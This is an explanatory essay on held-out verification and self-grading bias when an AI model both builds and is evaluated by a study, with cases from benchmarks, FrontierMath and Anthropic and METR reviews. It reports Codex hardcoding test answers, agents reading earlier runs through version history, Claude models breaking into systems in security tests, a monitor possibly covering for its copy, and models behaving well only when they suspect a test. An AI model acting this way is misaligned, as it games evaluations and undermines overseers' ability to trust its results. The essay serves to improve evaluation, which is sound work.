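To find a mistake that two harnesses share, the researcher needs **held-out verification**, which means checking a result against items, labels or known answers that the model under study did not help to make and cannot access. For the Curie question, the researcher could use the Nobel Foundation's list of laureates. Most questions have no such list, so someone has to make the comparison material and keep it away from the model.

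### What to hold out, and from whom

A researcher can hold out several things:

- **Items** are the test questions or tasks.
- **Human labels** are people's verdicts on a sample of the outputs.
- **Planted known answers** are outputs with a certain verdict. In the study of false assumptions, the researcher could write 25 answers that plainly correct the user and 25 that plainly do not, and mix them in with the real answers that the judge grades.
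- **The analysis plan** does not have to be secret. The researcher fixes it before any results exist, which holds the results out from whoever writes the plan.

The researcher also has to decide who must not see the held-out material. The model may have learned it in training, or may find it in its working context, meaning the files, prompts and notes it can read while it works as an assistant. The researcher may see it too early and adjust the study to fit.

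| | Held out from training | Held out from the assistant's working context | Held out from the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Write new ones and do not publish them | Keep them out of every folder the assistant can open | Adjust prompts on other items |
| Human labels | Do not publish them | Have the assistant write the judge's prompt without them | Grade before looking at the judge's verdicts |
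| Planted answers | Write new ones for each study | Do not tell the assistant which they are | Have a colleague plant them and keep the list |
| Analysis plan | Usually unnecessary | Fix it before the assistant sees any scores | Fix it before seeing any scores |

An unpublished question is probably not in the training data, but Claude has still had access to it if the answer key was in the folder where Claude wrote the harness. Testing a commercial model also means sending the questions to the developer's servers, and the developer could then use them to train later models.

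### Optimising against a visible test set

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, measured how much a score can diverge from real performance when an agent can see the test. They asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to write a program that uses an error-filled speech-recognition transcript to identify which verses of the Quran a person recited. Each agent had an hour or 30 experiments, whichever came first, and kept a change only if it improved the score. The score adds up three kinds of error, so lower is better, and a program that does nothing scores 2. Each agent did the task three times.

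In the first study, a script scored the programs on the same 258 recordings the agents were working with, and its failure reports printed the correct verses. Codex averaged 0.007 and Claude 0.078. Both had arrived at the same general method, and Codex was ahead by a factor of roughly two after 13 experiments, about when Claude stopped. Codex then continued and began to write answers into its programs. Its final programs contained 19, 39 and 41 verse numbers, while Claude's contained none. One Codex program also had a rule that returned the verse for one specific garbled transcript.

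For the second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues gave the agents 151 recordings and held out 107. They also removed the correct verses from the failure reports, told both agents about the held-out set and gave each run its own copy of the files. Codex stopped memorising verses but still did much better on the visible recordings. In two of its three runs, its score (lower is better) was about 0.008 on the visible recordings and 0.08 to 0.09 on the held-out ones. Claude's best run scored 0.044 on the visible recordings and 0.080 on the held-out ones. An agent can therefore overfit a visible test without copying answers. Since four things changed at once, the experiment can't show which change ended the memorising.

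The held-out recordings also showed that the researchers were wrong to expect Codex's programs to do badly on new data. Codex did better than Claude at finding the verses and dividing the transcript between them (0.085 against 0.121, where lower is better). Its average full score was worse (0.251 against 0.121) because one of its programs accepted a recording that was not a recitation. The held-out set had only two such recordings, so this one mistake added 0.5 to that program's score.

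Keeping the material out of the agents' working context was difficult. One Codex run used the project's shared version history to read the first study's logs and a Claude run's unfinished solution. Claude twice saved notes for "future runs on this repo" in its long-term memory. Nobody had told the agents not to do these things. The researchers discarded the Codex run and a Claude run that had started with the test file in view. After that, they started every run in a fresh folder with no history or test data.

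One of the two agents tested in the study also helped to write the harness. To limit the risk this creates, Askarbekuly and colleagues froze the data and scoring files before any run and recorded a digital fingerprint of each. The fingerprints prove that nobody changed the files afterwards, but not that the scoring script treats both agents alike. Held-out recordings can't show this either, because the same script scores them.

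### Recomputing a table and checking what is in it

Researchers often publish their logs with a script that rebuilds the paper's tables. Running the script shows that the analysis is reproducible, meaning that the published numbers follow from the logs, but it doesn't show that the logs are correct.

In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) studied BARBICAN, their research group's program for screening an AI agent's tool calls for hidden malicious instructions. Claude wrote some of the analysis scripts, launched some of the runs and cross-checked the arithmetic, but the study is not about Claude, so it was only a development tool. The published files include a record of every run and a script that recomputes the main tables. A fresh run exactly reproduced BARBICAN's earlier result on 25,000 test prompts, catching 80.67% of the attacks and wrongly blocking 4.16%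 of the harmless prompts.

On a separate set of prompts taken from public collections, none of them among the original 25,000, BARBICAN caught 31.2% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 18.0% of the harmless prompts. A public detector called Prompt Guard 2 caught 78.2% of the same attacks with about as many false alarms, so most of these attacks could be detected. Of the original prompts, 20,519 came from the project's own generator, and BARBICAN contained handwritten rules for patterns that the generator produces. Some labels also described a prompt's form rather than its harm. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş report all of this themselves, and recomputing the 80.67% figure would not have revealed it.

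An unchecked grader can hide a finding in the same way. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in six languages. Claude wrote analysis code for the study and wrote or translated many of the questions. Before the judge model finished grading, the researchers drew 1,080 answers without using its scores. They graded these by hand without seeing which model wrote each answer or what the judge decided, and locked their ratings before comparing them with the judge's.

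On a multiple-choice test, the judge passed 66.0% of the sampled answers, while human reviewers passed 37.9%. Yeom and colleagues replaced the judge on that test with a program that compares the chosen letter with the answer key. Models scored 19.8 points higher on English questions than on Hindi ones when the program graded them, but 3.8 points higher when the judge did. The published files reproduce the paper's tables, but files containing only the judge's verdicts would have reproduced the 3.8-point gap equally well.

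The replacement program agreed with the reviewers 98.1% of the time on whether the chosen option was right. That figure is slightly inflated because the researchers settled the program's rules after the reviewers had finished, so the labels were no longer held out from the people writing the rules.

Saved logs are still worth keeping because they let researchers fix some errors without running the models again. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two faults found in January 2026 in its hardest set of mathematics problems. One was in the grader, so Epoch AI could regrade the saved answers. The other was in the wording of a problem, so the models had answered the wrong question, and Epoch AI had to run that problem again on every model that had scored above 10%.

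### When the hand check fails

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* checked both of its model-based steps by hand and is a good example of acting on the result. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared what autonomous coding agents said they would do, what they did and what they reported afterwards, across 5,851 sessions. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the plans and the reported claims from the agents' text. Most of the sessions came from Claude Code, so the extracting model was from the same family as most of the agents studied.

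To check the plan extraction, the researchers compared 50 passages with the 171 planned steps the model had extracted from them. They judged that 33 steps were not in the text and that the model had missed nothing in 41 passages. Combining the two rates gives a score of 0.814, above the pass mark of 0.75 they had set in advance.

In the other check, a person and the model each judged whether the log of an agent's actions supported a claim in its report, such as "All tests pass". The person judged 99 claims without seeing the model's verdicts and found support for 36, while the model found support for 66. They agreed on 56% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.185, which is not far above chance. In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the model found support and the person did not.

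Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore concluded only that the true share of unsupported claims is probably higher than the 35.3% the model found. They kept their main finding, that reports mention only about one action in eleven, because a lenient model, however large its error, could only have made the reports look more complete.

### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

A hand check can be used to correct a model judge's results, as well as to pass or fail the judge. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes how to do this with a small number of reliable human labels and a large number of possibly biased machine verdicts. The method measures the judge's error on the answers that people have labelled and subtracts it from the judge's result on the rest.

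Suppose a judge grades 2,000 of Claude's answers and passes 80% of them. People and the judge both grade another 200 answers, chosen at random from the same source. (The numbers are invented.)

1. **Take the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers.** This is 80%.
2. **Measure the judge's error on the labelled answers.** The judge passes 162 of the 200 (81%) and people pass 142 (71%), so the judge is ten points too generous. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this correction the rectifier.
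3. **Subtract the error.** The corrected pass rate is 80% − 10% = 70%.
4. **Work out the margin of error.** Chance affects both the correction, which rests on *n* = 200 answers, and the judge's pass rate, which rests on *N* = 2,000. The 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / *n* + variance of the judge's verdicts / *N*)

For each labelled answer, the difference is 1 if only the judge passed it, −1 if only the people did and 0 if they agreed. Suppose they disagreed on 28 answers, or 14%. For a net gap of 20, the judge alone must have passed 24 of these and the people alone 4. The average difference is 0.10 and the average squared difference is 0.14, so the variance is 0.14 − 0.10² = 0.13. The variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.13/200 + 0.16/2,000), or 5.3 points.

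| Method | Pass rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts alone | 80% | ±1.8 |
| Human labels alone | 71% | ±6.3 |
| Judge's verdicts corrected with human labels | 70% | ±5.3 |

The judge's verdicts alone give a very precise but wrong rate. The corrected rate is more precise than one based only on the human labels because the judge and the people usually agree, so their differences vary less than the human verdicts do. The gain is modest, since people would have to label about 282 answers to reach the same margin without the judge, which means its 2,000 verdicts replaced about 82 human labels. More verdicts would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would only bring the margin down to 5.0 points. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for calculating in advance how many human labels a study needs, and warns that researchers who treat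 predictions as labels will collect too little data.

A bad enough judge makes the corrected estimate worse than the labels alone. The claim checker in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* would be an example. If its 99 claims were a simple random sample, which they were not, the human labels alone would have a margin of 9.5 points and the corrected estimate at least 11.7. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the judge a weight, λ, that depends on how useful it is:

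pass rate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the 2,000 − judge's rate on the 200)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 removes the judge's influence. In the example, the best weight is about 0.68, which gives 70.3% with a margin of 5.0.

The method makes no assumption about how the judge works, so Claude could grade its own answers and the correction would account for any general leniency towards itself. But it makes assumptions about the data that are easy to break in a hurry. The labelled answers must be a random sample of the same kind of answers as the rest. If the 200 labelled answers were Claude's first drafts and the other 2,000 were drafts it had picked with the judge's help, the correction would be too small. The formula also treats answers as independent, so five answers to one question shouldn't count as five separate pieces of evidence.

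The judge must also be fixed before anyone uses the labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the predictions must be independent of the data used for the estimate. If an assistant rewrites the judge's prompt until it agrees with the 200 labels, the judge will look more accurate on those answers than it is on the other 2,000. The assistant needs a different set of labels for revising the prompt.

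### A separate correction for each model

Now suppose the same Claude judge also grades Gemini's answers, and people label 200 of those as well.

| | Claude's answers | Gemini's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate on 2,000 answers | 80% | 74% |
| Judge's pass rate on the 200 labelled answers | 81% | 74% |
| Human pass rate on the same 200 | 71% | 72% |
| Correction | −10 points | −2 points |
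| Corrected pass rate | 70% | 72% |

The judge scores Claude six points above Gemini, but correcting each model's score separately puts Gemini two points ahead. A researcher who labelled only Claude's answers and subtracted ten points from both scores would get 70% for Claude and 64% for Gemini. Subtracting the average correction of six points would give 74% and 68%. Claude leads by six points either way. Self-preference is a difference in the judge's error between models, so subtracting the same number from both scores can't remove it.

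A shared correction also makes the false lead look certain. The error in the correction cancels out, so a six-point lead would have a margin of error of only 2.6 points. If each model has its own correction and the judge disagrees with people on 10% of Gemini's answers, Gemini's lead is two points with a margin of 7.1, so the study can't show which model is better. Doubling the labels to 400 for each model would reduce the margin to about 5.4.

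Yeom and colleagues found that a judge's error varied between models, but not in the direction that self-preference would suggest. Their judge was fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-14B, one of the ten models under test. On free-text answers, the judge's pass rate for that model was 20 points below the reviewers' rate, with a confidence interval from 10 to 30. For the other models, the judge's rate ranged from 12.7 points below the reviewers' rate to 4.2 above it. Lowering Qwen2.5-14B's score to correct for assumed self-preference would have increased the error.

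The judge's error also varied with the language of the answer. On one test, the error was zero for English and Korean, but the judge's score for Hindi was 14 points too low. Each estimate rests on only about 50 answers. A comparison between languages would also need its own corrections, and people have to produce more labels for each group added to the comparison.

### Worn-out sets and wrong labels

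A held-out set gets less useful each time someone makes a decision based on it. If a researcher tries 20 prompts on 200 held-out questions and every prompt has a true score of 80%, the best will score about 85% by luck, even if no questions have leaked.

Askarbekuly and colleagues disclosed that they used their held-out recordings to compare the finished programs, try two ways of combining them, and choose the best single program for their app. That program scored 0.079 (lower is better), while the handmade program it replaced scored 0.760. The gap is too large to be luck, but 0.079 is probably a little too good because they chose the program using the same recordings. Only new recordings would give an unbiased score.

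Human labels also contain errors. Both agents in that study independently flagged the same suspicious label in their training data and declined to fit it, and the researchers reviewed the label and found it was wrong. Yeom and colleagues checked 144 versions of questions from their multiple-choice test and found major defects in 38, mostly in translation. In some, an answer option that was a fraction had become a date.

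Prediction-powered inference treats human verdicts as the truth. If people wrongly pass an extra 3% of the answers, the corrected rate will be three points too high, and more labels from the same people will not fix it. The raters may also share the model's mistake, such as one about Curie's prizes.

People can also disagree about what counts as correct without anyone making a mistake. The reviewers in the study by Yeom and colleagues rejected answers that chose the right option for the wrong reason. This is why the program that read only the chosen letter matched their judgments of the chosen option on 98.1% of answers, but matched their overall verdicts on 85.6%.

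Held-out verification also takes labour. If Claude writes the questions to save time, they may leave out whatever Claude is unaware of, so they would be new to the model but not independent of it. Labelling can take less time than researchers expect. At two minutes each, one person could label 200 answers in less than seven hours. Writing new questions in a specialised subject costs far more, and whoever pays for them may want access to them.

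### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Epoch AI built the mathematics test FrontierMath with OpenAI's money. In early 2025, a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, set off a dispute about what OpenAI could see. Epoch AI's reply, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had both the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI was still finalising this set, and *bruce's shortform*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, warned readers not to take Epoch AI's earlier comments to mean that it already existed. So when OpenAI announced its record score in December 2024, nobody outside the company could compare it with a score on held-out problems.

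OpenAI promised verbally not to train on the problems, but a developer can inflate a model's score without training on the test. The developer can use the test to choose between versions of the model or to decide what to work on next, which has the same effect as picking the best of 20 prompts.

Epoch AI later published the missing comparison. By early 2026, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, the easier part of the test, and to 28 of the 48 in Tier 4, the hardest. The table combines results from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

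| OpenAI model | Problems with solutions OpenAI had | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Epoch AI saw "no evidence of over-fitting" in GPT-5.2 Pro's result. In Tier 4, both models did much better on the held-out problems, which OpenAI had never had, the opposite of what cheating would produce. But a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, which suggests that the held-out problems were easier. If they were, the comparison could mask a modest advantage from access.

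In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the 53 whose solutions were held out. Epoch AI says this difference is not statistically significant, but with so few held-out problems, only a gap of about 15 points or more would be. OpenAI also had the statements of those 53 problems, and a developer with good mathematicians or a good model could work out many of the solutions.

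Testing another company's model, such as Claude, on the same two groups would help tell whether difficulty or OpenAI's access explains GPT-5.4 Pro's gap. If Claude also does ten points better on the 237 problems, they are probably easier. If it does equally well on both groups, OpenAI's access is a more likely explanation.

The largest fault found later was errors in the problems themselves, not access to them. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked the flags, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The scores in the table predate these corrections. If no correct answer could have earned credit on a third of the problems, GPT-5.4 Pro's overall 50% on Tiers 1–3 would amount to about 75%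 of the sound ones.

Holding out solutions could not have revealed these errors, because keeping a solution secret does not make it correct. The review depended on a model, which would probably miss any mistake it shared with the answer key.

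## Disclosing the double role or excluding the model

Building a harness twice and labelling answers by hand take time, and many researchers will do neither. They can still disclose the model's double role in a few sentences, or build the study's tools without the model being studied, which may add weeks of work.

### What a disclosure lets a reader do

Disclosing the model's double role lets readers give the results less weight and shows anyone checking the study which part to rebuild first, but it doesn't correct errors. If Claude's answer key gives Marie Curie the wrong prize, the score is just as wrong after the researcher discloses that Claude wrote the key.

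How much less weight depends on the details. In the earlier example of a test that a flaw can disable, a pass cuts the chance of a flaw from 20% to 2.7% if the flaw never disables the test, but hardly changes that chance if the flaw usually disables it. A reader who learns only that Claude "assisted with coding" can't tell which case applies.

Suppose the researcher writes instead that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the parser before anyone had collected answers, that a parser written by a Gemini model disagreed with it on 41 of 1,000 answers, and that a person who read all 41 found Claude's parser wrong on 12. The reader now knows which model wrote the parser, what it could see at the time, who checked the parser and how many errors that check found. Those 12 errors can change the score by at most 1.2 percentage points, so the main remaining concern is mistakes that both parsers made.

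Researchers can disclose only what they know. An assistant that drops a crashed run while writing a long program may not mention it, and a researcher who writes the disclosure from memory months later will leave it out. Saving the assistant's session logs helps because someone can search them for such choices.

### What conferences and journals ask for

Conference and journal rules mostly distinguish models that help write a paper from models that form part of the method. For its 2025 meeting, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS told authors to describe any language model that was an important, original or non-standard part of their core method, but exempted models used only for writing, editing or formatting. ICLR, another large conference, told authors to disclose any use of a language model in papers for its 2026 meeting. The Nature journals asked authors to document language model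 use in the methods section, unless the model only polished the text. These rules change often, so authors need to check the current wording.

A harness written by a model doesn't fit clearly into either NeurIPS category, because writing a harness is not editing, and model-written code is now so common that few authors would call it non-standard. A researcher could therefore follow the 2025 rule and never mention that Claude wrote the code that tested Claude. Under ICLR's rule, the researcher would have to disclose this, though perhaps only in a line about coding assistance. The guidelines by Baltes and colleagues ask authors to name each model and the stage at which they used it, so a careful reader could work out that one model had two roles. An editor could get the same information by asking authors whether any model they tested, or another model from the same developer, also helped with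 the study.

### A disclosure that contradicts itself

Even a long disclosure can leave readers unsure what happened. For *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe*, Flynn (2026) gave 13 AI systems scenes from Flynn's own science fiction novels and asked questions with no right answer, such as whether a man who builds an army knowing that it will be destroyed, and denies it hope, is guilty of a moral crime. Systems could earn up to three points for each of four qualities, including tolerance of unresolved conflict and reflection on their own limits. Only Claude scored 12 out of 12. Grok and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored 11, ChatGPT 9 and Gemini 4.

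Claude also helped Flynn to review the literature, revise the draft and discuss the method. Flynn discloses this in a separate section and lists four controls:

- Claude had no part in designing the questions or choosing the scenes.
- Claude answered under the same conditions as the other systems, which did not know that they were in a test.
- Claude did not see the scoring rubric before or during the evaluation.
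- Flynn scored the answers without Claude's involvement.

Flynn says these controls reduce the problem but do not remove it, partly because Anthropic trains Claude to show the qualities that score highly on the scale. Flynn wants a researcher who has never used Claude as a development tool to replicate the 12 before anyone treats it as settled.

But in the method description, Flynn writes that Claude used the rubric to do the primary blind scoring of all 13 systems. Flynn repeats this in the abstract and calls Claude the "primary LLM scorer" in the acknowledgements. If that is right, the claimed control on scoring was not in place, and the control on the rubric holds only for the copy of Claude that answered the questions.

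The passages may be compatible. Flynn also says that the final human scores are Flynn's own, so Claude may have scored the answers first and Flynn afterwards. But in the results table Flynn gives one score for each system without saying whose it is, and does not report how often the two agreed. The paper is marked version 42, so one passage may instead be left over from an earlier draft.

It matters who awarded the points because Claude leads Grok by a single point, given for reflection on its own limits. If Claude gave itself that point, a small self-preference would explain the lead. If Flynn gave it, the lead depends on the judgement of someone who had worked with Claude, which is a weaker reason for doubt.

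Flynn did remove Claude as a judge for a follow-up question because Claude was also a subject, but the same reason applied to the main evaluation. Gemini Pro and Copilot Pro judged the follow-up answers, and Flynn calls them a "conflict-free" panel, although Gemini and Copilot were among the systems they judged. Copilot Pro gave Claude 12 points, Grok 11 and Copilot 9, while Gemini Pro gave all three 9. Flynn reports that the judges ranked the systems identically, with a correlation of 1.00, but Gemini Pro's ties reduce it to 0.86. Claude still came first or joint first with both judges, which is better evidence for its high rank than the earlier, disputed score of 12.

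ChatGPT's role is unclear too. Flynn chose it to check consistency between two human raters, partly on the grounds that it had not helped develop the paper, but the acknowledgements list it among the models that assisted. Readers can spot these contradictions only because Flynn disclosed so much, and a vaguer disclosure would have looked more consistent.

The replication Flynn asks for would not settle the main doubt, because a researcher who had never used Claude could repeat the study with Claude as the scorer and get another 12. The scorer needs to change as well as the researcher, and people should grade at least the answers from the three leading systems.

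### Separate roles and a one-way rule

In Rocchia's study of missing data in agents' reports, GPT-5.6 Sol was the subject and Claude was the judge. Rocchia states that models also assisted "beyond their roles as subject and judges" and lists what they did. Claude agents wrote the harness and the analysis code and drafted the protocols and the paper. GPT agents looked for faults in the protocols, the code and the manuscript. GPT reviewed the second-phase protocol in eight rounds, and a Claude agent reviewed it in one, before Rocchia finalized it.

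This arrangement still has a double role, because the reviewer came from the same model family as the subject. A GPT reviewer might miss the same ambiguity in a log that misled GPT-5.6 Sol. One of Rocchia's checks makes this less likely. When asked directly whether any tool call had left data missing, the subject answered yes for all 110 logs that met the structural requirements.

Under Rocchia's rule that human grades could cancel a claim but not create one, a claim also fell if Rocchia agreed with the judge less than 80% of the time in any sizeable category. The rule had different effects in the two phases:

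| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does a fuller record format make the model's record mention the missing data? | Does that format make the answer itself flag the missing data more often than an instruction to be honest? |
| Judge's result | 29 of 100 records with the full format, 5 of 100 with a shorter one | No significant difference |
| Agreement with Rocchia | 15 of 15 positive verdicts, 14 of 15 negative ones | 11 of 15 in the category that decided the comparison |
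| Outcome | Rocchia kept the claim | Rocchia claimed neither an effect nor its absence |

Outsiders can partly check that Rocchia followed the rule. The human labels for the second phase appeared in a public repository about nine minutes before the results. For the first phase, both were uploaded together, so outsiders cannot tell from the public record which came first. Rocchia acknowledges that such a repository is not an immutable registry.

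The one-way rule lets an author cancel an inconvenient result, so it suits only an author who wants to find an effect. Someone testing a model for dangerous behaviour on its developer's behalf would need the opposite rule, under which human labels could add a failure but not remove one.

### Whether to keep the model out

When Claude is both the subject of a study and a tool for building it, the study relies on Claude being right, so it can miss the places where Claude is wrong. Excluding Claude from the building work removes that reliance. For some conclusions, such as that a model is safe to release, a mistake would be far worse than the extra work of excluding it, so researchers should reach those conclusions without Claude's help.

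The apparatus relies on Claude most where Claude writes an answer key or grades prose from its own knowledge, as with GPT-5.1 and Python's version rules. It relies on Claude much less for a program that adds up verdicts, because a person can check the program's total on ten invented verdicts. Excluding the model from writing the answer key is therefore more important than excluding it from writing the program.

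Excluding a model ends the reliance only if researchers exclude enough. Suppose each new Claude model rewrites a random third of a company's testing code. After three models, about 30% of the original human code is left, so banning the newest model from the code would leave most of its predecessors' work in place.

The substitute may also make the same mistakes. Suppose that Claude answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 50 wrong. A key that Claude wrote repeats all 50 mistakes. A key by an older Claude model has 100 errors, which have a correlation of 0.5 with the newer model's mistakes, and a key by a person has 30, with a correlation of 0.1. (The numbers are invented.)

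| Who wrote the key | Claude's mistakes that the key exposes | Correct answers it marks wrong | Claude's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 of 50 | 0 | 100% |
| An older Claude model | 12 of 50 | 62 | 92.6% |
| A person | 45 of 50 | 25 | 93.0% |

Claude's true score is 95%. The older model's answer key and the person's give almost the same score, but most of the answers that the older model marks wrong are right, and it misses three-quarters of Claude's real mistakes. A researcher who compared only the scores would wrongly think the two keys equally good. A rival company's model would probably do better than the older Claude model, but not as well as its separate origin suggests, because models from different companies also share many errors.

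The drawbacks of excluding the model are growing. Claude already writes most of the code that Anthropic merges into its products. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks that AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. A safety team that gave up its AI tools while the rest of the company kept them would have less time to test each model and would probably run fewer tests.

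Some jobs are also too large for people. After discovering that Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for other cases (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute each, people would have needed about 77 working years to review them.

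The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is only modest evidence that it misses few incidents. A scan that detected 80% of incidents would find all four known ones about 41% of the time, and one that detected half would find all four 6% of the time. Adding a few dozen invented incidents to the transcripts could have tested the scan better, without anyone having to read millions of transcripts.

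Researchers can exclude the model from some tests and use it for others. In the earlier example, passing one independent test cut the chance of a flaw from 13% to 1.7%. Passing instead a test that the same flaw would have disabled would have left the chance at about 13%, however little work that test took to build with Claude's help. One independent test is more useful for detecting a flaw of this kind than any number of dependent ones, but dependent tests are still useful for detecting other flaws.

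Another objection to exclusion is that the strongest model may be the best reviewer. Epoch AI's AI-assisted review found errors in FrontierMath that the benchmark's expert authors had missed. This is a good reason to let a model look for faults, because people can check each one it reports. A clean review from the model under study should still count for little, because it gives people nothing to check.

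A model may also report faulty questions selectively. If Claude reports 20 questions as defective, and it had answered 18 of them wrong, removing them would raise its score. Somebody who doesn't know how any model answered should decide which questions to remove.

### Claude's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic lets its models review studies of other models in the same family. For the May 2026 system card of Claude Opus 4.8, it asked Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, whether a near-final draft of the alignment section misrepresented anything important or left out concerns that staff had raised. Mythos Preview could read many of the company's internal Slack channels, which held most of the staff's discussion of the assessment, and could direct other agents to search them. Anthropic calls this review an experimental source of additional assurance.

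The review tests whether the published text matches the internal discussion. This is useful because outsiders cannot read the Slack channels and employees are unlikely to reread thousands of messages. But if a harness wrongly retried failed runs and nobody at Anthropic noticed, the reviewer would find no message about it.

Mythos Preview was also not a neutral choice, because it comes from the same family as Opus 4.8, and the section under review describes it as Anthropic's best-aligned model and uses it as the standard of comparison. Anthropic could not easily have used a rival's model, because it would have had to send confidential messages to a competitor. It could have run another developer's open-weight model on its own computers, but that model would have been a weaker reviewer.

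Staff could test how reliable such a review is by preparing ten copies of the draft, removing a different known concern from each, and counting how many of the omissions the reviewer finds. If it found nine, readers would have some reason to trust a favourable verdict on the real draft, but if it found only three, they should ignore that verdict.

The practice has continued. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment", and the September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has one too.

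Anthropic has also used an older model as a grader. In some tests for Opus 4.6, the model monitored another copy of itself and could overlook the copy's bad behaviour. Opus 4.5 did most of the grading, so that Opus 4.6 would not judge whether it had covered for its copy. Anthropic saw nothing concerning. This choice of grader makes sense if the worry is that the new model has acquired a goal of protecting itself.

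But it is in tension with another part of Anthropic's case, which METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) quotes. Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 is unlikely to have dangerous goals because its training and capabilities are similar to those of Opus 4.5. Greater similarity between the models strengthens this argument but makes Opus 4.5 a less independent grader. METR thinks the changes between the models may be large enough that good behaviour by Opus 4.5 gives no strong assurance about Opus 4.6. That weakens Anthropic's argument but makes Opus 4.5 a somewhat better grader.

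### METR's outside reviews

METR objected to those tests mainly because it expects models to recognise that such scenarios are artificial, so a model might behave well only because it suspects a test. Even a fully independent grader would not fix this, because correct marks would then provide little evidence of how the model behaves in real use.

METR agreed in March that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

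Anthropic privately told METR that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a hidden task unnoticed, had methodological problems, and that the model's real performance was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in other experiments. Nobody has linked these problems to the model's role in debugging its own tests.

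METR recommended that Anthropic use several different language models for important reviews, such as searching training tasks for incentives to seek power, and ideally have people verify the results. Its reasons were that models might collude and that a single model might miss something. METR also suggested reserving some alignment tests and never using them to adjust a model, so that the results would reflect general alignment rather than success at familiar tests.

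METR's later reviews differed in how much the reviewers could see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* from the internal version of the August report alone, and called their review relatively lightweight. METR's reviewers also had extensive private data for the November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

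| Review | What the reviewers saw | Anthropic's control over publication | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Unredacted report, a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Could redact or veto | Risk very low but not negligible |
| October | Internal report only | Could redact or veto, but redacted nothing | Risk probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited |
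| November | Private report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information, and METR could say whether it had | Risk low, but the models had plausibly crossed the warning threshold for automated research |

A reviewer who reads only a report depends on the company's description of its tests. The October reviewers could criticise Anthropic's reasoning, and they judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. But they could not have found a parser that rejected valid answers. To find such a bug, an outsider needs the code and stored outputs, or enough access to build a second version of the tests.

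Preparing for outside review can also improve a company's work. Anthropic's first search for security incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some runs with internet access. Staff noticed the gap while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

The March review shows why readers benefit from seeing earlier drafts. Anthropic revised its report after METR's comments, and METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its list. METR (2026) published both versions of its review and recommended the one about the original report. If it had published only the later version, readers would not have known how much of the reasoning had needed correcting.

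### Matching the controls to the stakes

The rule below draws on these cases and arguments. It is not a published standard, and nobody has tested it. It depends on how important the conclusion is and what role the model plays besides being the object of study. Each level includes the controls of the level above it.

| Stakes | The model is also a development tool | The model is also a measuring instrument |
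|---|---|---|
| **Low:** exploratory work that others will not rely on | Name the model, its version and its jobs. Test the harness on scripted answers with known scores. | Have a person grade a random sample of about 50 answers. |
| **Medium:** a published score or a comparison between models | Have a person or another family's model rebuild the parser and analysis from a written specification. Read every disagreement and a sample of agreements. | Use a judge from outside the families under comparison. Correct each model's score separately with human labels. |
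| **High:** a decision to release a model, or a claim that it lacks a dangerous ability or goal | Build at least one decisive test, from the questions to the final score, without any model from the family. Give outsiders the code and outputs and the right to publish. | Let people decide the grades that could change the conclusion. Count faults that the model reports, once people have confirmed them, but not its failure to report any. |

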